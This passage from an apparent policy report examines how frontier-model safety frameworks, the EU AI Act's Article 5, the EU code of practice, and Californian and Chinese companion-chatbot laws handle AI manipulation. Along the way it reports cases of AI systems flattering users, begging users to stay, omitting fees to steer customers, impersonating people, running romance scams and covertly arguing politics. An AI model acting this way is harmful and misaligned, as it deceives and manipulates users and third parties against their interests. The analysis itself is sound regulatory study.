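Developers can test a model before releasing it. Akbulut and colleagues argue that these tests should count manipulative attempts as well as changed minds, because testers can reliably observe a model's behaviour in advance. In their policy conversations, however, the model that used more manipulative tactics did not change more minds, so counting attempts is of limited use for predicting how many minds a model will change.

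In September 2025, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model crosses the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro, which was far more persuasive than the cards in the finance studies, had not reached any of the framework's thresholds. The findings are compatible, because an experiment with imaginary savings can't show severe harm. But the definition contains no number, so outsiders can't tell what experimental result would cross the threshold.

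OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside risks such as cyberattacks. In 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion, higher than in any other category. It dropped the persuasion category in April 2025. The revised framework covers only severe harm, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI judged that persuasion did not fit. It also argued that persuasion mostly needs remedies across society. The company said it would deal with its own part by prohibiting the use of its products to manipulate political views and by investigating influence operations.

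The evidence on average effects gives this decision some support, since no experiment has come close to showing harm on that scale. But the decision also lets a company release a model that slightly influences a very large number of people without assessing that influence in its most demanding safety process. Ten days after the change, OpenAI finished releasing the update that flattered its users. The old framework would probably not have caught that update, because its persuasion tests measured how well a model argued, not whether it flattered people.

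OpenAI still has to consider manipulation in Europe because it signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025 that helps makers of the largest models show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers, and mentions multi-turn conversations in which people can't reasonably detect the influence. This description is much closer to the cases in this report than the ban in Article 5 is.

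Signatories to the code must assess the risk, decide whether it is acceptable and reduce it if not, but they choose many of the tests themselves. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had stronger powers to supervise these companies and enforce their duties, as the lawyers Massa, Grech and Scicluna point out. Meta refused to sign, but the duties in the Act still apply to it.

### Limits on emotional design and memory

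California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies must tell users that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think it's human, and they must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the companion isn't human and suggest a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

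An early version of the bill would also have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which keep people coming back as slot machines do, but legislators removed that provision. The remaining rules do not prevent the clingy goodbyes, because a companion can remind an adult that it is an AI and still beg her to stay.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 barred companies from making dependence a design goal and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. It also required companion services to offer an easy way out and to stop promptly when a user asked to leave, either by pressing a button or by typing. An app that answered "good night" by hinting that it had one more thing to say would have broken the draft rule.

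There is no good evidence yet on whether either law has changed how companions behave. The Jessie experiment suggests that a rule like the Chinese one would work if companies obeyed it, since hardly anyone kept writing after a neutral goodbye. Enforcement against companion apps has so far relied on older laws. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million in 2025, though for failures such as processing users' data without a legal basis and lacking effective age checks.

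The case for limiting memory is weaker. Personalisation added little in the *Science* study, and nobody has tested the romance agent with its memory switched off. A strict limit would also remove a feature many users like. Letting people see and delete what an assistant has stored about them would take less away from them, but it wouldn't help a scam victim who doesn't know an AI is involved.

### A duty of loyalty

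A duty of loyalty would require the company behind an assistant to put the user's interests ahead of its own, as a solicitor must with a client. The best-known proposal of this kind, by the American legal scholar Jack Balkin, would treat companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries". In the EU, anyone who distributes insurance already has a similar duty to act in the customer's best interests.

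Under such a duty, the bank's assistant could not have steered its customer to the more expensive fund by leaving out the fee, and a shopping agent could not have accepted a manufacturer's money to put its product in the basket. Disclosing the conflict of interest might not protect customers as well. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure may not make a model exaggerate more, because a model has no conscience to ease, but people would probably still discount its advice too little.

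The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company that lives on advertising can't be loyal to its users while its directors owe their loyalty to shareholders. This is a reason to expect weak compliance or expensive business changes. A more basic limit is that the duty protects only the agent's own user. The maintainer whom the AISI agent pressed, the Reddit posters and the targets of romance scams were not users of the agents that deceived them, so a loyal agent might treat them just as badly on its user's behalf.

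### What Article 5 prohibits

The EU also bans some manipulation outright. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025 and has four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, so that she takes a decision she would not otherwise have taken.
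4. That decision causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* reads the second condition broadly. The word "purposefully" does not require a human purpose, so the ban can cover a system that picked up manipulative techniques in training, for instance by learning to exploit people's feedback. The chatbot that came to encourage drug use in simulated therapy chats shows the kind of behaviour the Commission has in mind. The ban can still apply when a person notices the influence but can't resist it, so if the father who made his daughter feel guilty about New York were a chatbot, her noticing would not be enough to exempt him. A model's ordinary factual errors usually don't count as deception if its maker has warned users and taken precautions.

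The third condition is narrower and requires the effect to be substantial. Authorities normally assess the effect on an average member of the group that the system targets, but they can consider a particular individual when the manipulation is highly personalised. Drawing on consumer law, the Commission notes that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a person's decision, so an assistant that says only true things could still mislead.

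Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The factors the Commission lists are the harm's severity, its cumulative effects, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. Short-lived harm may count if it happens often. It also matters whether the company could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like Article 5(1)(a), it requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. It does not require that the system impair people's ability to make an informed decision, because the people it protects may have less of that ability to begin with. Poverty counts as a specific social or economic situation, and debt or temporary unemployment may. Loneliness does not, because anyone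 can be lonely, but exploiting it can still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. Its guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority on interpretation. No regulator appears to have published a decision under either ban, so applying them to a particular case is partly guesswork.

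### The farewell, the scam and the covert assistant

| Condition in Article 5(1)(a) | Companion's clingy goodbye | Romance scam run by a model | Assistant that covertly argues politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Material distortion of behaviour | Doubtful | Yes | Probably not |
| Significant harm | Unlikely for most adults | Yes | Hard to show |
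| Likely outcome | Lawful, unless dependence follows | Prohibited | Lawful |

The goodbye probably doesn't meet the ban's harm requirement. Even the most effective version delayed people only briefly, and a regulator would need evidence of the effects after hundreds of such evenings. According to the Commission, a companion app can fall under the ban if it makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with a risk of suicide. An app that uses human-like design to be more appealing and hold people's attention does not, if it is unlikely to cause unhealthy attachment or serious harm. The month-long trials found mostly small effects on ordinary adults, which favours the companies. A case involving a child would be stronger, because the Commission treats fostering unhealthy attachment in children as an example of exploitation under Article 5(1)(b).

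Consumer law may suit the goodbye case better, because the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm. Its test is whether a misleading or aggressive practice is likely to make an average consumer take a decision about a product that they would not otherwise have taken. Under Commission guidance, continuing to use a service is such a decision.

The romance scam meets every condition, and the Commission's examples include a chatbot that impersonates a friend or relative to commit a scam. But fraud was already a crime, and a fine won't deter a gang that holds trafficked workers in Myanmar. The ban may add more against the companies that sell the software, because it covers putting a system on the market as well as using it, so an authority could act before a victim loses her savings. The law also applies to companies outside the EU when people inside it receive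 the system's output, though collecting a fine from them would be harder. It is much less clear that the makers of the underlying models would be liable, especially if they had taken reasonable steps against misuse.

The covertly arguing assistant is the clearest case of hidden influence among the three. The Commission's description of lawful persuasion includes explaining the system's objectives, which this assistant doesn't do. But the shift in opinion in Kalla's experiment was tiny and may have been zero, so it is hard to call it a substantial distortion. A changed opinion on economic policy also doesn't obviously harm the person who holds it. The Commission treats harm to society as something that can make individual harm worse, and here there may be no individual harm. If the true effect were 5 points across a whole electorate, it could matter enormously, and the ban might still not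 apply.

Other laws come closer to covering this case. The AI Act classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and record-keeping. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. If a party paid for the hidden arguments, the EU's regulation on political advertising would probably require the assistant to disclose the sponsor. An owner who used them for his own reasons might not be covered by that regulation.

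### Would a wider ban catch health advice?

Dropping the significant-harm condition would extend the ban to the goodbye and the covert assistant. The usual objection is that it would also ban much useful persuasion. Health campaigns, for example, often try to change people's behaviour by worrying them. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. It falls outside the ban only because temporary discomfort is not significant harm and the health benefit outweighs it, so it would be illegal without the condition.

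That example does little to justify the exemption, since a smoker who wants to stop could agree to the techniques beforehand. The objection is stronger for ordinary advice. A chatbot that tells a father his smoke is making his daughter's asthma worse is appealing to guilt, but it is also telling him a fact he needs. Regulators would have to separate such cases from manipulation, and on harder examples DeepMind's automated judge often disagreed with human raters about which ones were manipulative.

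A ban based on how much a system changes people's minds would be worse. Models persuade best with facts, so the ban would first restrict well-informed arguments, including those that talked people out of conspiracy theories.

A better rule would restrict concealment without limiting how persuasive a system can be. It would forbid a system from posing as a person, or from pursuing someone else's aim while hiding that aim from the user, whether or not anyone could prove harm. The smoker's chatbot would only have to say that the health service runs it and wants him to quit. Saying so would probably not make it much less persuasive, because announcing the intent to persuade did not clearly weaken the effect of the conversations about conspiracy theories. Romance scams, the Zurich personas, the bank's assistant and the covert political assistant would all break the rule.

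It would not cover the companion's goodbye, because the user knows she is talking to an app and can guess that its maker wants her to stay. That case needs a rule about the app's design, like the Chinese draft's requirement to let users leave when they ask.
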